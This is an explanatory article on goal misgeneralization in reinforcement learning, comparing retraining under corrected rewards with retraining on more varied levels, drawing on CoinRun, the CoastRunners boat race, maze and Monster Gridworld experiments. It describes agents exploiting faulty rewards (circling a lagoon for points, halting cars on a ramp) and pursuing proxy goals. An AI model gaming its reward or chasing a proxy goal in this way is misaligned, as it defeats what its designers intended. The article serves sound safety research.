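# Reward interventions versus training-distribution interventions in goal misgeneralization experiments

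## What are goal misgeneralization and the two interventions?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. The best-known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. An experimenter who finds such a failure can retrain the agent with different rewards or in different situations. These two interventions test different explanations of the failure.

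### The CoinRun failure

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle courses they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a course and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward in the game is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A program generates each course from a number, so experimenters can produce as many different courses as they like.

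In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated courses, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers tested them on courses with the coin at a random accessible spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end as competently as before. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

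Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure with a different learning algorithm and added a control in which they made the coin invisible. The agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would, so they may have kept some tendency to move towards it. The agents clearly kept their skills. In selected videos on a companion website, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, the character dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and the episode then times out with zero reward.

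Describing the failure precisely requires a few definitions, which follow *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A *policy*, π, gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. A *level*, θ, is one generated instance of an environment, such as one CoinRun course. The *training distribution*, Λ, gives the probability that the training program draws each level. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each step the agent takes, based on the state before, the action and the state after. In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, R is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

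The return of a policy in one level is the total reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

V^R(π; θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. CoinRun work commonly uses γ = 0.999, which makes a coin reached after 50 steps worth about 9.5 and one reached after 500 steps worth about 6.1. Averaging over levels drawn from Λ gives the *expected return*, V^R(π; Λ), which ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize.

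In every level of the original training distribution, the coin lies at the right-hand end. A policy that heads for the coin wherever it is can therefore take the same route, and earn the same return, as a policy that runs to the right-hand end. No amount of training on those levels can favour the coin-seeking policy based on return alone. "Go to the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, meaning that it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

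Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, and *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal can reduce return under the intended reward. Moving the coin away from the wall turns most CoinRun courses into distinguishing levels, though presumably not all, since an agent heading for the wall will still pick up a coin that lies directly in its path.

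Training on 100,000 different courses did not prevent this because the courses varied in their terrain and obstacles, but never in where the coin lay relative to the end. Langosco and colleagues list two likely preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The first is a varied training environment, because an agent that trains on too little variety tends to memorize action sequences and does not learn robust skills that could be misdirected. The second is a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee the failure, because the goal the agent learns also depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and the learning algorithm, which are their built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies that use simpler features or bring more frequent reward, and in CoinRun moving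 right appears to have been easier to learn than moving to the coin.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions on behaviour in the new environment: the policy earns low reward, and it still looks goal-directed. To make the second condition formal they compare two explanations of a recorded trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation an agent with some goal produced it. On the other a "device" did, that is, a fixed rule of response that does not optimize anything. Each explanation gets a probability:

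p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over candidate reward functions and the second over candidate devices d. The weights η are each candidate's prior plausibility. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule then ranks the goals that could explain the behaviour.

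The definition has limits as a working test. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they carried it out only in a small gridworld. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is "going right" rests on its visible behaviour. The definition also doesn't specify what "low" means, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. This matters little in CoinRun, where an episode earns either the full reward or nothing, but it would matter in a task where pursuing the proxy goal earns an intermediate reward.

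Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, whether or not it is trained with rewards. They call a system *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to perform the task well there would take little training compared with learning from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* if it performs well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

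The main difference between the two definitions is the capability condition. A CoinRun agent might run expertly to the right but never have learned the kind of jump needed to reach a coin on a high ledge, and be unable to learn that jump quickly. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count its zero score as goal misgeneralization, since the running is goal-directed and the reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have got the coin even with the right goal. The definitions plausibly agree on the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, since reaching a coin partway along a course takes much the same running and jumping as reaching the end.

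Later work has mostly kept to the same idea. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that performs competently but towards unintended goals on inputs outside its training distribution. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) names the training distributions alongside the training objective, so that an agent misgeneralizes relative to both. (In older texts the phenomenon also goes by "objective robustness failure", the term in an earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper.)

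### What it is not

Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralization from a *failure of capability* when they scored their CoinRun agents. They counted a capability failure if the character died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. They regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, because a competent system with the wrong goal can use its competence to reach very bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

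*Specification gaming* is harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralization by watching the agent. In specification gaming, a system does something unintended that scores well because the reward it trained on is wrong. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had wanted the agent to collect coins but had written a reward of 10 for touching the end wall. An agent trained on the standard courses would run right, and if someone then moved the coin, the agent would run past it, just as the real agents did. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can specify a proxy that works well in training but fails afterwards, and that the result resembles goal misgeneralization.

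The training reward function gives the unintended behaviour a high score in specification gaming and a low score in goal misgeneralization. The hypothetical agent gets its full 10 for touching the wall, while the real one gets nothing because its training reward function rewards only getting the coin. For the same reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the CoinRun goal as correctly specified. This way of scoring assumes that the reward function applies to every level, including levels that the training program never sampled.

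Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is underspecified, so several goals fit everything the agent saw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction.

### The two interventions

If the same run past the same coin can have either cause, watching the agent more closely will not settle which one is at work. Changing the training might. It helps to write a training run as a function of three inputs:

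π = T(R, Λ, σ)

R is the reward function, Λ is the training distribution, and σ is the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's initial weights. T is everything the experimenter does not change, including the network architecture, learning algorithm and training length. Brown and Young similarly treat each agent as the output of its training pipeline and try to predict its behaviour in new environments from the pipeline alone.

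A *reward intervention* replaces R with a corrected reward function R′ and holds Λ fixed, so the experimenter compares T(R, Λ, σ) with T(R′, Λ, σ). In the hypothetical case above, the experimenter would reward the agent for the coin instead of the wall and train again on the same courses. The comparison tests whether the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

A *distribution intervention* replaces Λ with a different, usually more varied distribution Λ′ and holds R fixed, so it compares T(R, Λ, σ) with T(R, Λ′, σ). In CoinRun, the natural choice is to place the coin at random in some share of the training levels, as Langosco and colleagues later did, while keeping its reward at 10. This tests whether the training levels failed to separate the right goal from a proxy.

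The formula includes the seed because it can change the outcome of training. Shah and colleagues note that when two different policies both do well in training, random effects such as the initial weights help determine which one the agent learns. Reusing the same seed does not remove the problem, since a new reward or a new set of levels changes the course of training from early on. A fair comparison therefore needs several seeds for each condition. Shah and colleagues averaged their CoinRun results over ten seeds.

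Adding new levels while holding R fixed can correct the agent only if the reward function is also right in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and add that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. The assumption is safe in CoinRun, because the intended goal is to reach the coin wherever it is placed. In a task where the reward only approximates what people want, a wider range of levels may include situations that nobody considered when writing the reward function.

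The answer to both questions can be yes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for a system that trains on an imperfectly specified goal and also generalizes badly. The hypothetical designers who rewarded the agent for touching the wall are in that position. If they switched the reward to the coin and retrained on the same courses, they would recreate the training set-up of Langosco and colleagues, and the agent would probably still run past the coin.

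## What does retraining under a corrected reward show?

A reward intervention starts from an observed failure. The experimenter trains a new agent from scratch under the corrected reward R′, keeping the levels, training length and network the same, and then tests it in the situation where the old agent failed.

The agents trained under the old reward R and the new reward R′, with several seeds for each, also need to be compared on the same measures. R and R′ may be on different scales, so the agents' own training scores are not very informative for this comparison. The useful measures are how often the failure occurs and how much return each agent earns under R′.

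### Reading the outcome

If the failure disappears after retraining under a corrected reward R′, it depended on the wrong reward, at least with these levels and this learning algorithm. It may also have depended on other things, and changing one of those might have removed it too. R′ can also differ from the old reward in more than its target. If R′ gives reward more often, the agent may learn the task faster, and an agent that had failed from lack of practice would improve even though it never had the wrong goal.

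If the failure persists after retraining, the wrong reward can't be the whole explanation. Either the agent has learned a proxy goal or it lacks the skill the task requires. In CoinRun, the way the character fails largely distinguishes the two. The definition of a capability that Shah and colleagues use suggests a more direct test, which is to train the agent briefly where it failed and see whether it learns the task much sooner than an untrained agent would. A persistent failure doesn't show that the old reward was right, since the hypothetical agent rewarded for touching the end wall would probably have kept running past the coin after its reward was corrected.

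Sometimes retraining under a corrected reward replaces the old failure with a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the usual practice as trial and error, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does, edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and starts again. A new failure after such an edit may only mean that the edited reward has its own fault.

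### Scoring the behaviour before retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Each of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun training runs took about 30 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, so five seeds under each of two rewards would take about 300 hours. In a footnote, they suggest a check that needs much less compute, which is to calculate the reward that the training reward function assigns to the bad behaviour. A high reward points to specification gaming and a low one to goal misgeneralization.

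Whether a score is high or low depends on what else the agent could have earned in the same level. One way to write the comparison is

Δ = V^R(π; θ) − V^R(π_int; θ)

where θ is a level in which the failure appeared, π is the failed policy, π_int is a policy that does what the designers wanted, and R is the reward function from training. If Δ is positive, the training reward favours the bad behaviour. If it is negative, the agent is losing reward by behaving as it does. Take a CoinRun course in which a competent player reaches the coin after 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the coin is worth about 8.2. The agent that runs past it earns 0, so Δ is about −8.2.

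The result is even starker in a three-dimensional world that Shah and colleagues studied, where an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and a penalty for visiting them in the wrong one. In training, the agent often had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

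In other cases, the failure is harder to detect. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned reward for opening chests and used up one key on each. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests. It still earned reward for the chests it opened, but the detour delayed some of that reward and so lowered its discounted return. This failure shows up when the agent is compared with a policy that stops collecting keys once it has enough, but not when one checks only whether the agent earned any reward.

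The check has to use the reward function itself. The agents' *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, would be a poor substitute. Langosco and colleagues ran their CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so running to the wall would look like success if this critic were used to score it.

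A low score alone does not establish goal misgeneralization, because a character that falls into a saw on its way to the coin also earns 0. The agent must also be visibly doing something competent. A high score shows that the reward is wrong in that level, but correcting the reward may not fix the agent's behavior, as the end wall example showed. It still makes sense to score first and retrain afterwards. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend making sure the scoring function is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization.

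In CoinRun, the original reward R was already the intended one, so the corrected reward R′ is the same function, and retraining under it would only repeat the original experiment and its failure. Raising the coin's value to 100 wouldn't help either, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The training set-up also normalized rewards.

### The boat race

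The scoring check gives the opposite result for CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that has been a standard example of a faulty reward since Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

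The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. If we take human play as a rough stand-in for the intended policy, Δ is positive. Training on a wider range of courses with the same scoring would leave the incentive in place, because circling in this lagoon would still score more than finishing the course.

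The remedy therefore has to involve the reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a *shaping reward*, a payment along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward assigns each state a number Φ(s), such as how far along the course the boat is, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

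Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is 0 whenever an episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every policy that starts from the same state, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. A boat that circles back to its starting point returns to the same potential, so it gains no shaping reward from the loop.

A plausible R′ for CoastRunners would reward finishing, with discounting to favour speed, and add a potential-based reward for progress. Circling for ever would then earn less than finishing. OpenAI reported no retraining run to show whether an agent would learn to finish under such a reward. It instead proposed learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's episodes, and training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward for this one. The last proposal looks like a distribution intervention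 because it widens what the system trains on, but its purpose is to obtain a better reward function. The diagnosis in CoastRunners is convincing, though it rests on the scores alone.

### Experiments with a true reward

In 2022 the evidence became more systematic. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards across four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulator of COVID-19 policy, a simulator of blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each faulty "proxy reward" with a "true reward" that stood for what the designers wanted, trained agents on the proxy reward and evaluated them on the true one. (A proxy reward is a function that designers write, whereas a proxy goal is one that an agent picks up in training.)

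Some of the proxy rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity from the intended one, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The true reward reflects average commuting time, but the proxy reward used average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway moved faster, but it left the cars on the ramp stuck.

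Five of the nine proxy rewards reduced true reward in this way, four of them suddenly once the network passed a certain size. A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards didn't prevent this loss. The other four proxy rewards caused no such loss, so a wrong reward doesn't always produce a failure. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally still scored more points in the game because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

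These results also show why a reward intervention has to hold network size fixed. If an experimenter corrected the traffic reward and switched to a smaller network at the same time, the cars would merge again. The experimenter would then credit the new reward with an improvement that the smaller network might have produced under the old one. Training length matters for the same reason. In Riverraid, training on a reward that penalized jerky movement too little initially raised the true reward, but longer training then lowered it.

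Pan and colleagues scored one set of agents under two rewards but did not report agents trained on the true reward, so their study is not a reward intervention. It does not show how well the agents would have done if trained on the true reward, although some smaller networks did better, which suggests that the tasks were not too hard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares agents trained on the proxy reward with agents trained on the true reward. It uses traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from the earlier study and adds a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the gridworld, the robot also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered.

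The table gives the median true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured across five seeds. Higher values are better. The base policy is a reasonable starting policy for each task, such as a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator.

| Task | Trained on proxy reward | Base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −2.65 |
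| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy reward gave a worse result than the base policy, and training on the true reward gave a better one. The differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. Even in the pandemic simulator, where that variation was largest relative to the difference, the gap between the two trained policies is about four times the larger standard deviation. These failures depended on the wrong reward. They appeared in the environments the agents trained in, so the comparison doesn't show how either policy would behave in new ones.

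Laidlaw and colleagues also improved performance without correcting the reward, by training agents on the proxy reward with a penalty for states and actions that are rare under the base policy. In the gridworld, the best version of this method scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 from training on the true reward. The failure therefore required both a faulty reward and the freedom to stray far from the base policy's behaviour. Training on the true reward also doesn't set an upper limit on performance, because the learning algorithm can fail to find the best policy even when the reward is right.

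Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same four kinds of task to test whether a faulty reward can be repaired from limited feedback. Their method keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. The method then pairs episodes from that policy with episodes from a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and collects a judgement of which episode in each pair is better. It fits g so that the repaired reward predicts these judgements, under the standard assumption that episode τ₁ is preferred to τ₂ with probability σ(r̂(τ₁) − r̂(τ₂)), where σ is the logistic function and r̂(τ) is the episode's total discounted reward. Additional terms keep g small where the proxy reward already ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise favour lowering the worse episode's reward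 over raising the better one's. The next round trains on the repaired reward.

The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks, averaged over three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different seeds, a procedure close to the one at the start of this section, and the improvement held up reliably. However, a failure that disappears at one training budget can evidently return at a larger one. Longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made performance worse in the glucose task, presumably because the policy began to exploit an error that remained after the repair.

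### Agreeing on the intended reward

All of these experiments had a true reward because the researchers had declared one. Even the preference judgements in the repair experiments were simulated from that known reward. Outside a benchmark, R′ is only the designers' latest attempt to write down what they want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the *ideal objective*, which describes the behaviour the designers have in mind, from the *design objective*, which they actually use to build the system. A reward intervention replaces one design objective with another. If the new one is also wrong, a failure that persists after retraining may reflect the new error, and an apparent fix may count as one only under the new reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem in a language-model experiment. They did not train on their designated true reward because they found that a policy could exploit it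 too.

The intended reward can also be undecided for the test situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding mazes where the red line lay in its path. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers cared about lines, and correct behaviour if they cared about yellow things. "Reach the yellow line" fits both goals, so somebody has to decide which was intended before the scoring check or a retraining run can show whether the agent misgeneralized.

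People can also disagree about which reward is the true one. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated a measure of the patient's health risk as the proxy reward and the expected cost of treatment as the true one, taking the position of a patient who cannot afford the safest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues, and later Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, made health the true reward and cost the proxy. An experimenter who accepted Pan and colleagues' 2022 labels would correct the reward by replacing health risk with cost, but the later papers treat much the same change as the fault.

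## What happened when the coin was moved in training?

The reward in CoinRun was already the intended one, so correcting it could not help the agents that ran past the coin. The remaining option was to change the training levels. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin in random places in some of the levels, and goal misgeneralization became much less common. Shah and colleagues made a similar change the same year, both in CoinRun and in a small gridworld. All of these agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, so the results are better evidence that such a change can work than of how much variety a larger system would need.

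### Random coins in a share of the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random spot. If p is the share of levels with a random coin, the training distribution is

Λ_p = (1 − p) Λ_end + p Λ_rand

In Λ_end the coin is always next to the right-hand wall, and in Λ_rand it can be anywhere the character can reach. Everything else was the same as for the original agents, including the reward of 10 for the coin and the 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 generated levels.

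The agent was trained with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which alternates between playing the game and adjusting the network to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each round. In these runs, it stopped encouraging an action once that action was 20 percent more likely than when the agent played the round. The network chose each action from a single image of the game, with no memory of earlier ones.

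The researchers counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on test levels where the coin is always at a random spot.

The rate of goal misgeneralization is harder to interpret than it seems, because it can fall even when agents collect no more coins. A character that dies early in a test level has neither collected the coin nor reached the end, so it does not count as a case of goal misgeneralization. If agents started dying more often on the test levels, the rate would fall. The capability measure might not reflect the extra deaths, because it comes from other levels.

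Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels "greatly improved" goal generalization, and that more randomization helped further. They attribute this to the agents learning to pursue the coin. That is the more likely explanation, especially since Shah and colleagues later found a similar improvement in reward, which an agent can earn only by reaching the coin.

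Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that training with 2 percent "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is a stronger claim than the original "greatly improved", since an improvement can leave some failures. They point out that Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero, so the series does not show where the improvement begins. In their own 2025 experiments with other games, it took about 10 percent in two environments and 1 percent in a third. The CoinRun series is the only experiment in the 2022 paper in which some agents had encountered the test conditions in training.

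The effect of 2 percent is surprising because such a small share barely changes the average reward. Suppose that a coin-seeking policy, π_coin, and a policy that runs to the right-hand end, π_right, earn the same return whenever the coin is at the end. The difference between them over the whole training distribution is then

V^R(π_coin; Λ_p) − V^R(π_right; Λ_p) = p [V^R(π_coin; Λ_rand) − V^R(π_right; Λ_rand)]

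A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much more reward an agent would get by seeking the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It still got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, apparently by chance. If we ignore discounting, a perfect coin-seeker would gain only about 4.1 more points per random-coin level. When 2 percent of training levels have random coins (p = 0.02), that averages about 0.08 points per training level, or less than 1 percent of the 10 points available.

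However, the agent still had many chances to learn from the 2 percent of levels with a random coin. In the original game, Cobbe and colleagues ended every episode after at most 1,000 steps. If the same limit applied here, 200 million steps contained at least 200,000 episodes, about 4,000 of them with a random coin. In those episodes, the agent earned 10 for touching the coin and nothing otherwise, so PPO received a strong signal whenever the character happened to touch it. The other 98 percent of levels did not teach the agent to ignore the coin again, because a coin-seeking policy does just as well there. This may be why so few levels had such a large effect, although Langosco and colleagues did not test the explanation.

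### The invisible-coin baseline

An agent that ignores coins still collects some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. An agent that misses coins at this rate has misgeneralized completely.

Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins did somewhat better than this baseline. A weak attraction to coins would be unsurprising, because the agent saw a coin every time it earned a reward in training and was never penalized for moving towards one.

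Armstrong and colleagues suggest a different explanation for a similar gap in their results. Their baseline was a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. They think the trained agent plausibly did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. They saw the agent run past coins, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

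This can explain the gap in Langosco and colleagues' results only if their baseline policy was also less skilled than the agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that the two baselines differ. The gap could also result from the way Langosco and colleagues counted failures. If a coin in an unfamiliar place confused the agent and made it die or get stuck more often, it would reach the end less often, and its rate of goal misgeneralization would fall below the baseline even if it had no attraction to coins.

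When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, reward barely changed, which suggests that any attraction to the coin is weak. The effect of randomizing the coin's position in training can be measured without settling this, because Langosco and colleagues scored agents trained with and without random coins in the same way.

The baseline matters more when researchers use it to express the size of an improvement. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method, and the agent trained with it got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, about 13 percentage points more than their standard agent. They describe this as more than a fourfold improvement because they subtract the baseline from both figures before comparing them, which leaves 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points.

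### Moving the coin a short distance

When the coin is placed at random in 2 percent of levels, it rarely moves, but it can end up anywhere. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could move. They chose a starting point x and placed the coin at random between x percent and 100 percent of the way along the level, in steps of 10 percent. The coin then fell until it landed on something solid. They trained agents on ranges of different widths and tested each agent on other ranges as well.

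Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level did well with coins anywhere, unlike those trained with the coin fixed at the end. Shah and colleagues conclude that even mild variety in the coin's position produces the intended goal, and say that more diverse training "prevents" goal misgeneralization here. Their companion website has videos of these agents collecting coins in different parts of the level while dodging monsters and obstacles.

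The coin moved only short distances in Shah and colleagues' experiment, but it seems to have moved often. Their procedure seems to allow three positions, at 80, 90 and 100 percent of the way along the level. The coin would then be away from the end in about two-thirds of the training levels, compared with 2 percent or less in the smallest non-zero case that Langosco and colleagues tried. Shah and colleagues found that small, frequent movements can be enough, and Langosco and colleagues found that large, rare movements can help a great deal. Neither experiment tested movements that were both small and rare.

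The two CoinRun experiments also differ in other ways, so their results cannot be compared number for number.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of a moved coin | Any accessible spot | From x% to 100% of the way along the level |
| Training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO, another method that learns from the agent's own play |
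| Memory of earlier images | No | Yes |
| Main measure | How often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Average reward over 1,000 episodes, out of 10 |

These differences also make the agreement between the experiments more convincing, since more varied coin positions helped with two algorithms, with and without memory, and on two measures. Shah and colleagues also averaged over ten seeds, which makes their result more reliable because a single small agent can be unrepresentative. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of Langosco and colleagues' maze with the yellow line. Agents that differed only in their seed sometimes learned different goals, and some outliers appeared only about once in 500 agents.

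It is less clear what the agents trained on the rightmost 20 percent had learned. The test results are evidence against a policy that runs to the end of the level and only then looks for the coin, because it would do well in training but badly on coins near the start. A policy that runs right and grabs any coin close to its path would do well in both training and testing, because a character that crosses the whole level passes near most coins. High scores with coins anywhere do not distinguish this policy from one that seeks the coin from the start.

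### Moving the cheese in a maze

A maze separates these two policies better, because an agent that takes the wrong branch may never come close to its target. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they tested the agents with the cheese in random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

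*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes these agents in more detail. A region of size n is a block of n × n squares in a 25 × 25 grid. Size 5 covers 4 percent of the grid and size 16 covers 41 percent, though some of those squares are walls. Each network had about 3.5 million parameters and trained for as long as the CoinRun agents, on the same number of levels and with the same reward of 10.

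In most of the training mazes for the size-5 agent, the cheese was not in the corner square, so an agent that went to that square and stopped would have missed it. These mazes are distinguishing levels for the proxy "go to the corner square", as Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the term. There were many more of them than there were random-coin levels in the 2 percent CoinRun run, but the agent still failed to learn to seek the cheese reliably.

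Mini and colleagues tested the size-5 agent on about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, so the agent could not collect the cheese on its way to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In the rest, it either went to the corner or reached neither.

Mini and colleagues used three measures of distance to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps along the path. The agent was more likely to turn towards the cheese if the cheese was close by in the image.

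The network had also learned to track the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (out of 128 at one layer) that did this, and replaced their activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So an inability to detect the cheese was not why the agent went to the corner.

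A rule such as "head for the upper right, and turn off for cheese that is near" would explain most of this behaviour. It also works well throughout training, because all the cheese there is near the upper right. Moving the cheese within a small region reduced the reward for following the original proxy but barely reduced it for following this more complicated one. A level can therefore only distinguish the intended goal from particular proxies, and an experimenter who rules out one proxy may leave another in place.

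This may also be why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. Heading right brings the character close to most coins, so a rule of this kind does little harm there. In a maze, the agent often has to choose a branch while the cheese is still far away. But the two experiments also used different algorithms and networks, and no one ran both games with the same set-up to isolate the effect of the layout.

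### Longer episodes in Monster Gridworld

In CoinRun and the maze, the situations missing from training were different starting layouts. Shah and colleagues also built Monster Gridworld, a game in which the missing situations come later in the same episode. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple earns 1 point. The agent loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield when caught, the monster and the shield both disappear and its score doesn't change. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, and on apples once the monsters are gone.

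The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on short episodes can do well by always preferring shields to apples, even though it never earns reward for picking up a shield.

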